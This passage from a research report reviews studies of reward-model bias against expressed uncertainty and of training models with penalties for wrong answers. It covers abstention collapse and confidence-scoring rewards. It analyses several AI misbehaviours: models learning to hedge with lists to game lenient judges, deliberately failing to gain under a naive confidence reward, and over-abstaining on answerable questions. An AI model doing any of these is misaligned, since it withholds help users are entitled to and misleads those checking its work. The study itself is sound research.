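Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided both problems by using complete answers they knew to be right or wrong. They tested the OpenAssistant reward model again, along with four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank responses. The questions covered mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is...") and an uncertain one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

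In their view, a good reward model should rank these answers in the same order as OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, from a direct right answer down to a direct wrong one. All five reward models broke this order by favouring direct wrong answers over wrong answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by 22.6% on average when only that answer carried the phrase of doubt.

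The preference for direct wording is a fault because it stays the same when the answer is wrong. It is fine on right answers, since users gain nothing from a caveat on a correct fact. A reward model with this preference gives direct wording a flat bonus, like the one in the earlier example that removed every reason to hedge.

A second test measured whether reward models favour high stated confidence on right answers in particular. Fein and colleagues adapted it from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which they credit with showing that preference-based reward models are commonly biased against expressed uncertainty. In that paper, Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to possible responses. Fein and colleagues used "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because some reward models favoured particular numbers regardless of meaning. For each right answer, they recorded which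 confidence label scored best and whether the reward model had ranked that answer first, then calculated the correlation between the two. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, ranged from 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.350 for the best of the newer ones. Even the best therefore gave a language model only a weak incentive to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

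### Vague answers are not doubtful answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models favour vague answers more than people do. They call an answer vague if it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A specific answer about the benefits of exercise might explain that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. Their example of a vague answer expresses no doubt: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

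To isolate the effect of vagueness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrite the result to make it specific again. Comparing the two rewrites removes the effect of rewriting. On 100 questions about language-technology research, four reward models favoured the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of the human judges in more than half of pairs. The questions required expertise, so three of the paper's authors served as the judges. Independent raters might have been less strict about vagueness.

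This result is compatible with a penalty on "I'm not sure". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A reward model that has learned both preferences gives its highest scores to answers that sound confident but are vague.

The distinction also affects how one might explain InstructGPT's reply about the cannonball, which combined a disclaimer with a list of outcomes. If its reward model resembled the ones in these tests, the list would have raised the reply's score more than the disclaimer, though the contractors' instructions to reward humility may have led that model to score disclaimers more favorably.

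Length complicates the comparison, because listing several possibilities takes more words than giving one answer. Fein and colleagues lengthened right answers to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477 and tested whether reward models still scored them above wrong ones. The OpenAssistant model did so more often when the right answer was longer. Several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did so less often. A long hedge could gain reward from an older reward model and lose it from a newer one, even if both score doubt the same way.

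### Hedged descriptions of images

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) report a clearer contradiction in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied VLFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated responses to questions about images. To limit the effect of length, they used only pairs whose word counts differed by 15% or less. The preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

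The share of responses with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% and 55.5%, so much of the gap comes from preferred responses that hedge several times. The type of phrase also matters.

| Phrase | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appears to be" and variants | 381 | 206 | 1.85 |
| "suggests", "suggesting" | 549 | 321 | 1.71 |
| "possibly" | 241 | 165 | 1.46 |
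| "could be" | 231 | 193 | 1.20 |
| "might be" | 252 | 220 | 1.15 |

"Suggesting" usually introduces an inference from something visible, as when a cup on a table suggests that someone is having a drink. It adds an interpretation and isn't an admission of ignorance, so GPT-4V may have been rewarding the extra detail. That doesn't explain why "possibly" and "may be" were also much more common in the preferred responses. None of these phrases closely resembles "I'm not entirely sure", the wording that lowered scores in Fein and colleagues' tests.

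Liang and colleagues also edited 96 answers about images and asked three recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) to grade both versions. The edits raised the average score by 0.17 to 0.20 points, from starting averages between 2.1 and 2.4. They added hedges such as "there appears to be", a stock opening about "the visual information in the image" and a closing sentence of filler. The test shows that style affects the grade, but it can't separate the effect of hedging from that of the other changes.

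Part of the increase may have been justified. The graders had flagged between 56% and 64% of the original answers as containing hallucinations. Changing a false "there is a dog" to "there appears to be a dog" makes the mistake less confident, and under Fein and colleagues' ranking, a less confident mistake should score higher.

### Human labels and AI labels

GPT-4V might favour hedges that human raters would have rejected, but Liang and colleagues report no human labels for the same pairs. For text, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared human and model preferences in *Feedback Forensics*, using MultiPref, a dataset in which human experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. All three groups favoured similar traits, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured them most strongly.

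Their measure of how far raters favour a trait, called strength, runs from −1 to 1. For wordiness, it was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in both sets from non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The groups differed most on wordiness, conciseness, structure, formality and bold text, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.08. Admitting uncertainty was not among these traits, so its gap was at most 0.06. This limit is loose because the two responses differed on that trait in only 14% of the pairs. Still, there is no sign here that AI raters of text reverse the human preference. The phrases counted and the use of images are therefore more likely explanations for the VLFeedback result, though nobody has tested them separately.

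Strength is easier to interpret after a conversion. Findeis and colleagues define it as

strength = relevance × (2*a* − 1),

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait, and *a* is how often raters chose that response. Solving for *a* gives these approximate figures for three sets of human ratings. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and PRISM concentrates on values and controversial topics.

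| The response that... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 41% | 54% | 49% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| ends with a follow-up question | 42% | 58% | 57% |

Raters favoured the more confident response in all three datasets. This is consistent with the finding that they do not favour emphasis, since a plain answer counts as more confident than a doubtful one. Admitting uncertainty had a weaker effect. It counted against a response on Chatbot Arena but made almost no difference in the other two datasets.

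The preference for refusals varied most between datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena chose the refusing response in only about one pair in eight, compared with 59% of pairs in MultiPref, probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a refusal may well be the right reply. A reward model could therefore learn to reward or penalise refusals depending on which prompts its developers collected.

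These percentages depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels of which response showed more of each trait. Findeis and colleagues checked those labels against their own on 101 comparisons. The check covered confidence, refusals and follow-up questions but not admissions of uncertainty, so the row on uncertainty is the least reliable. The last row counts any question at the end of a reply, such as an offer of further help, so it is weak evidence about clarifying questions.

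### What users say they want and what they reward

PRISM also recorded participants' stated priorities before they saw any responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares them with 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 on average, factual answers at 89 and safety at 81. Each participant then rated replies from up to four models to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100.

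Chen and colleagues estimated how a reply's rating changed with each of its features, holding the others constant. The figures below show the change in rating when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the reply | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer phrases | −2.14 |

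The caution phrases include "consult a", "seek professional help" and "it is important to note", so they cover many deferrals and caveats. With length held constant, participants on average neither rewarded nor punished these phrases. But a caveat usually makes a reply longer, and longer replies received higher ratings, so a reward model trained on such data might favour replies full of caveats even though the raters did not value the caution.

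The penalty on refusal phrases also applies to some complete answers, because the word list includes both "I cannot provide" and "as an AI language model", and models of late 2023 often put the second phrase before a complete answer. The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where participants may have thought holding back was more appropriate. Simple word-matching rules found complaints about refusals or evasion in the written comments of only 3% of participants.

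People who gave safety a high priority did not reward caution phrases detectably more than others did. Caution phrases did not make a reply seem safer to them either, so this result does not show that they misreported their priorities. Chen and colleagues also measured each attribute by how *other* participants perceived a model. By that measure, people who said they cared more about an attribute did give higher ratings to models that were strong on it. Users may therefore want a safe assistant without wanting more warnings. The analysis is observational, so unmeasured features could have influenced the results.

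Ratings of this kind do not measure how useful expressed doubt is to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an assistant answered questions about obscure capitals. Players could rely on the assistant's answer, gaining 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong, or look the answer up for 0 points. This scoring matches an error penalty of 1. Each condition had 25 players.

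When players saw only an answer's opening, they relied on plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time and on ones that expressed doubt about 10% of the time. In a longer version, they saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. When the assistant's doubt matched its errors, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

The researchers then introduced mistakes into the first 20 of the 50 rounds. In one condition, the assistant was emphatic about five wrong answers. Players' scores averaged 76% in the first 20 rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the assistant's wording was fully accurate by then. In another condition, the assistant expressed doubt about five right answers. Scores fell further at first, to 66%, but recovered to 98%. False confidence therefore did more lasting damage than unnecessary doubt. A rater who compares two single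 replies cannot observe this effect.

### Removing the bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Inside the model, each response becomes a long list of numbers, *h*, from which the last step calculates the reward. The researchers average these lists over doubtful answers, subtract the average over direct versions of the same answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents the difference in wording. They then remove that direction from every new response:

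*h*_corrected = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*.

At α = 1 the correction removes the whole component along *p*, and at lower values part of it.

Removing a preference for direct wording can reveal a weaker but more useful one. Suppose a reward model gives direct wording a constant lead of 2 points and adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on whether the answer seems right. Direct wording then leads by 2.5 points on right answers and by 1.5 on wrong ones. Without the constant, it leads by 0.5 on right answers and trails by 0.5 on wrong ones. Similarly, Fein and colleagues found that after the correction, each of the five reward models favoured direct wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and wording that expressed doubt where it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

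The method is less reliable for stated confidence. At α = 1, it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. The second model had been the best before the correction, and its direction apparently carried information about correctness as well as a bias. A weaker correction left that model's correlation almost unchanged.

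Bharadwaj and colleagues change the training data instead. They take pairs in which neither response is vague, have GPT-4o make the rejected response vaguer, and fine-tune the reward model to rank the original chosen response above it. After training on 1,000 such pairs, reward models scored the vaguer version higher about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with human judges fell by about 23 points. However, the vague response is always the rejected one in the new pairs, so a reward model might also learn to penalise general answers to general questions. The same method slightly increased disagreement with people about lists and flattery, which the original reward models had not overrated.

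Liang and colleagues replace the AI rater's judgment with a score for how well a response matches its image. They train a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, some of which respond to both pictures and words. The score is the share of the response's active features that the image also activates. When they used this score to pick the better response in each pair, hedges were almost equally common in the better and worse responses, with a ratio of 1.02.

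For human data, Zhou and colleagues suggest warning annotators about the bias or adding more examples of well-placed doubt. They caution that simply reversing labels could create new biases.

### From a preference to a trained model

How often a trained model hedges depends on both the preference in the data and the strength of the KL penalty, β. Suppose a model hedges in 20% of its answers before training, and a hedged answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one. Training reduces hedging to about 8% with β = 1 and to almost zero with β = 0.1. This calculation assumes that the answers differ in no other way, but real hedged answers may be longer, more detailed or more often wrong.

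Comparisons of models before and after training provide more direct evidence. Liang and colleagues used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs labelled by AI ratings. After training, it produced 2.3 times as many hedges across three tests. On one test, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The labels are a plausible cause, but the model may also have learned to hedge from the training responses, which other models had written. Even the rejected responses often contained hedges. The researchers also trained a version on the same responses with the image-matching labels. Its hedging rate would help separate the two causes, but they do not report it.

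Zhou and colleagues found the opposite change in text models. OpenAI's base model davinci and its supervised successor text-davinci-002 used words of doubt more often than emphatic ones, while text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, did the reverse. Meta's Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal between the base and chat versions, although the chat versions had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. The two papers are compatible if models learn different habits from different labels, but neither study retrained a model after changing only how the labels scored expressions of doubt.

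Preference data is even less informative about where a model will hedge. Raters see the finished text but not the model's chance of being right, and a count of hedges does not separate useful ones from needless ones. Two models could each hedge on 20% of questions, one on those it gets wrong and the other at random. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the accuracy of each model's plain and hedged answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on their corrected rewards, so it is still unknown whether removing the penalty on doubt would make models hedge more accurately or only more often.

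## Experiments that penalise wrong answers

Under the scoring rules described earlier, a model trained without a penalty for errors should stop saying "I don't know", and adding a penalty should make it say so again. Researchers have tested both predictions by training copies of one model with different points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The copies otherwise differ little, so a difference in how often they abstain must come mostly from the reward.

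### Training without a penalty

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) applied ordinary RLVR to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In each prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

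The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a necessary number removed. They use "refusal" for an "I don't know" response, which this report calls an abstention. Abstention fell in every model, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, nine of the twelve abstention rates after training were 2% or lower.

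All the training problems had answers, so abstaining never paid, and the models carried the habit of answering over to problems without answers.

Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table lists the results of ordinary training first, then those of the mixed training.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
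|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

Three of the four models recovered. The small maths model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set, at which point it abstained on about 90% of the test questions. Accuracy fell more on some other tests, by 3 to 10 points on a set of American competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

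The factual column is weaker evidence than it looks. That test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that said "I don't know" every time would score 100%. The tests that included answerable questions all covered maths or physics. The training data also had flaws. When the researchers checked a sample of 300 altered problems, about 13% failed.

A habit of caution can spread to questions where it is wrong, just as a habit of answering does. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small coding model to judge whether programs were correct or buggy. In one run, they trained it only on buggy programs. The model had recognised 80% of correct programs before training, but after 30 steps it called all of them buggy. Training that rewards abstention likewise needs to include enough questions on which abstaining is the wrong choice.

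The mixed training also leaves the model with an incentive to guess on problems that have an answer but are too hard for it. Changing that requires penalising wrong answers.

### A penalty of one point

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on factual questions. Both gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 1 point for a wrong one. The first also took away a point for abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know", while the second gave 0 for it. The second reward therefore has an error penalty λ of 1, which implies an answer threshold of 0.5.

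The experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. The model writes several responses to one question, and GRPO makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. With the penalty of 1, the average reward is −3/8, so the abstention is above average and training reinforces it. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8 and training discourages the abstention. GRPO therefore encourages abstention when the model's accuracy on a question is below one half and discourages it when accuracy is above one half, and the model never has to state its confidence. Under the other reward, an abstention and a wrong answer both score −1, so training never favours an abstention over an error.

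The table gives averages over four tests in which the models had no documents to consult. It includes a version trained by imitation, for which Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the example response when none of them was right.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
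| Llama, imitation | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, abstention scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, abstention scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, imitation | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, abstention scored as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, abstention scored 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Changing the score for "I don't know" from −1 to 0 took Llama from never abstaining to abstaining on almost half the questions. Its errors fell by two thirds, but its accuracy also fell by about 6 points.

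The comparison with imitation bears on Schulman's argument that a reward teaches a model *where* to express doubt better than examples do. The two Llama versions abstained about equally often, but the one trained with the reward answered correctly 11 percentage points more often and incorrectly 13 points less often. Better placement of abstentions doesn't explain the whole gap, because imitating reference answers lowered Llama's accuracy to 24.8% even when the examples contained no abstentions.

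The trained models did not follow the threshold exactly. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions need several facts in sequence, the Llama version trained with the penalty still answered 24% of the questions and got only a third of those right. Its score there was below 0, which is what a model would have scored by abstaining on every question.

### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, with different penalties for wrong answers, from 0 to 10. The last two columns below show the trained models' scores per hundred questions under two of those penalties.

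| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | Almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.25% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lost about one right answer in a hundred. A penalty of 10 removed most of the remaining errors but also about a quarter of the right answers. Each of these models scored best under the penalty it was trained with. That pattern held for three of the five penalties tested, and at the other two, models trained with neighbouring penalties had close scores. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its reward on the same problems, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

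The same group trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

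Two higher penalties had effects that the answer threshold does not predict. With a penalty of 10, abstention on *easy* puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether and did not recover. Never answering scores 0, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 earns 0.56 points per puzzle when a mistake loses 20 points. The training algorithm did not find that better policy or anything near it.

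Even when the model abstained selectively, it could often solve the puzzle on another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and gave it each puzzle again whenever it abstained. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

### Why a model can stop answering

In August 2026, a theory appeared that explains how a penalty can lead to total abstention when a better policy exists. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, treat the decision to answer as a gate that is open with probability *s*. Write *v* for the log-odds of answering, log[*s*/(1 − *s*)], and *v*₀ for its value before training. If the model's answer to a question is right with probability *q*, answering earns *m* = *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. Two forces then act on *v*:

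- the reward pushes it with strength *s*(1 − *s*) · *m*;
- the KL penalty pulls it back towards *v*₀ with strength β · *s*(1 − *s*) · (*v*₀ − *v*).

The reward and KL penalty terms both contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model stops answering, both terms therefore lose their effect on its decision whether to answer. For the reward, this happens because a model that almost never answers almost never earns the points that would train it to answer again.

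One of their simulations shows how this reduces performance on questions the model usually gets right. Half the questions have *q* = 0.9 and half have *q* = 0.2. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so answering is worthwhile only when *q* is above about 0.82. The best policy answers the first half, gaining an average of 0.45 points per question, and abstains on the second half, where answering would lose an average of 3.4. Training does not produce this policy.

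1. A model that answers everything loses almost 1.5 points per question on average, so the first updates make answering less likely.
2. The model uses the same parameters to decide about all questions, so the updates also reduce answering on those it gets right 90% of the time.
3. As answering becomes rare, the factor *s*(1 − *s*) shrinks, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty brings the answers back.
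4. The average reward rises from −1.5 towards 0 throughout, which looks like progress on a training chart.

Che and colleagues prove that the collapse depends on three conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, the decisions must share a limited set of parameters, and the model must choose whether to abstain during training. If every question had its own parameter, training would find the correct threshold.

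The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or abstaining, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. The model still knew most of the answers, since it was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

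In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

The collapse can be temporary. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed by step 10, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering again. By the end, its median probability on the easy questions was back at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65. Few developers would continue a run that long while the model answered almost nothing.

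### How an algorithm can change the penalty

Standard GRPO adds a further distortion because it subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer that loses λ points. The wrong answer receives a training signal of −√7, or about −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the loss. A single right answer among seven abstentions receives +2.65. So whatever penalty the developer chose, the model in effect trains with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

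On a question with *q* = 0.7 and a penalty of 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. When answers are rare in each group, however, the algorithm treats answering as worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points and makes it more likely. Once several answers appear in a group, the designed penalty takes effect again and makes answering less likely. According to Che and colleagues, the model ends up answering such a question roughly once per group of responses. How often it abstains therefore depends on the group size, which developers choose for other reasons.

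Che and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter gate on real question data. They trained full language models with an algorithm that omits the division, so nobody has yet isolated the effect in a full model. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained without the division, so their penalties of 2 to 20 kept their intended strength, and the division cannot explain the collapse they saw at 20.

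*TruthRL* is harder for the theory to explain, because its models abstained more without collapsing. Che and colleagues respond that the division leaves only a penalty of 1 unchanged, and that Wei and colleagues' training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points. The second point is plausible where the models had documents to consult. With documents, the Llama model that answered everything got 60% right on CRAG, a test of factual questions. Without them it got only 43% right, which loses points at λ = 1, yet the version trained with the penalty still answered 55% of the questions. If the training questions were as hard as the test, answering everything lost points in training too, and the model still learned to be selective.

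### When accuracy rises in time

A fixed *q* is a simplification, because training also improves the model's answers. Bottman and Oblomkov examined this in November 2026 by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct grade-school maths problems and allowing it to say "I don't know". Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Answering every problem therefore has an expected reward of zero at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34, and the simplest prediction is that the model keeps answering below this penalty and stops above it. They trained the model for 100 steps at each of four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and highest penalties and one at each of the other two.

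| Penalty | Multiple of 2.34 | Answer threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 99% or more in both runs |

In the run at 2.93, the model still answered 94% of new problems, although the simple prediction was that it would collapse. Its accuracy when answering had passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering gained points. At 9.38, accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but answering gains points there only above 90%, and the model stopped answering before it reached that level.

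In the runs at the lowest penalty, accuracy when answering rose from just over 70% to 79%. This suggests real improvement, because the models hardly abstained in those runs. When models abstain more, accuracy when answering could also rise because they skip the hard problems.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving answers and disappearing ones. They tested the idea more strictly on a logic task, where the model could either claim that a statement followed from given rules, for a guaranteed reward with no check, or argue that it did not follow, for a larger reward if a program accepted the argument. The guaranteed reward plays the same role as the 0 for "I don't know". In a control version, the program rewarded arguments at random, at the rate the untrained model would have earned, so improving the arguments brought no gain. They ran nine matched pairs in which the guaranteed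 reward was the better choice at the start. By the end, all nine control models chose the guaranteed reward almost every time. With real checking, five of the nine models were still mostly making the argument, and two more were in between. They ran no such control for abstention, and their abstention result at a penalty of 2.93 comes from a single run.

The race could also explain the behaviour of the puzzle-solving model, which stopped answering at a penalty of 10 and then recovered. At a penalty of 20, it may have stopped answering too soon to improve.

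The two theories agree that the danger begins when answering everything loses points on average, which happens when accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). Both groups also found that the model's decision to answer depends on more than its chance of being right on that question. At the penalty of 9.38, Bottman and Oblomkov's model abstained even on problems it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. At the lower penalties, it answered most of the problems that fell below the threshold. The model had largely learned whether answering gains points on average across its training questions, whereas Chow's rule requires it to judge each question separately.

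The two studies differ on how improving accuracy affects the collapse and on whether the collapse lasts. Che and colleagues derive their main result for a model whose accuracy stays fixed, and treat a model that improves fast enough to avoid the collapse as an exception. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the effect of this improvement and found that it matters near the critical penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe their collapses as apparently permanent, but most of their runs lasted 100 steps, and Che and colleagues' larger model recovered only after thousands. Neither set of runs settles how much the KL penalty matters in practice, and Bottman and Oblomkov kept its strength at one low value throughout.

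The race suggests that developers should start with a mild penalty and raise it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested an equivalent approach on the harder version of their logic task. They first trained a model with a reward given only for checked arguments, then switched to a harsher reward under which an untrained model nearly always took the guaranteed reward. After the switch, the model still made the argument at least 67% of the time in three runs, while models trained under the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. They mention that KARL, another 2026 project, also let its models explore before teaching them when to abstain, because a fixed penalty had locked in too much abstention early on.

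### Scoring a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose taking the choice to abstain out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α · *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, rewards honest reports. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the part of the reward after α · *Y* averages 0.79 if the model reports 0.7, 0.70 if it reports 1 and 0.30 if it reports 0. After training, the developer has the system say "I don't know" whenever *c* is below the chosen threshold.

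The extra reward for being right, α · *Y*, is needed to stop models from gaining by failing on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence earns 1. With α = 2, the first model earns 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39 on average and the second still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 removes the incentive to fail on purpose.

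This method cannot collapse as the gate did, because the model always gives an answer and a report, and its score always depends on both. In the simulation with *q* = 0.9 and 0.2, the method achieved 97% of the best possible score, while the model that chose when to abstain ended up answering nothing. In the trivia experiment with the smaller model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the larger model reached 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy.

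The researchers read this confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple trained formula, rather than from its words. Models that state their confidence in the reply may do less well. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalised models with one trained to report confidence in words, and applied a threshold to the confidence it reported. The two approaches scored about equally when wrong answers carried no penalty, and the penalised models scored higher at every other penalty. Che and colleagues say they have not tested stated confidence, and cite evidence that it tracks a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

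### One model for several penalties

Stating the penalty in the instructions, as Kalai and colleagues propose, does little on its own. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 released models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

The same researchers trained a single model on MATH with the penalty for a wrong answer drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and written into each prompt. The model abstained slightly more as the stated penalty rose, but it did not match the models trained on one penalty each. It had evidently learned a compromise between the penalties, which is what Kalai and colleagues expected from a model that has *not* been told the penalty.

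*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* combines the two ideas by training a model to output its probability of being right and to abstain when that probability falls below a level the user sets. The choice of algorithm also matters here, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase the difference between one stated penalty and another. Bottman and Oblomkov report that He and colleagues, who published a method for explicit confidence targets in October 2026, leave out the division for this reason.

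If a model reports its confidence accurately, the developer does not have to train it with several different penalties for wrong answers. The developer can instead set a minimum confidence for each use, such as 0.5 for homework help and 0.95 for drug doses.

### Larger models, longer answers and lenient graders

The models in these training runs had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants of late 2026 are thought to have. Larger models know more, so at a given penalty they are less likely to lose points overall by answering every ordinary question. But developers train each model on questions that are hard for that model. Che and colleagues point to a 2025 test of difficult factual knowledge on which at least 33 public frontier models had negative scores at a penalty of 1. A model trained on such questions would start under conditions where collapse is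 possible.

The tasks were also short, and a program could check the replies by comparing a number or a name with the reference and recognising the exact words "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues also deducted points for replies in the wrong format. These setups gave models no option to hedge.

Grading longer answers usually requires another language model as the judge, and it may mark a hedged answer as correct. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, each with a ½ probability of being correct, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Giving one of them scores ½ − 1.5 = −1 on average, and abstaining scores 0. If the judge accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, listing both candidates scores 1 every time. Raising the penalty would not discourage this, because the judge never marks the list wrong. It would only lower the average score for giving a single answer.

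A stricter judge reduces the problem but may not remove it. If the judge accepts such lists with probability ν and treats the rest as errors, a list has an expected score of ν − λ(1 − ν), which is better than abstaining whenever ν exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Whether the model should give a list or abstain then depends on the judge's leniency instead of the model's knowledge. With a penalty of λ = 3, a judge that accepts four in five lists would still teach the model to hedge where it should say "I don't know".

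Confidence reports have a similar weakness. Che and colleagues calculate that if a judge sometimes gives credit for hedged text, the incentive for honest reports weakens roughly in proportion to how often it does so. They limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. To penalise errors in open-ended writing, a developer would therefore also have to decide how many points a vague or many-sided answer deserves.

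## Experiments on training models to ask clarifying questions

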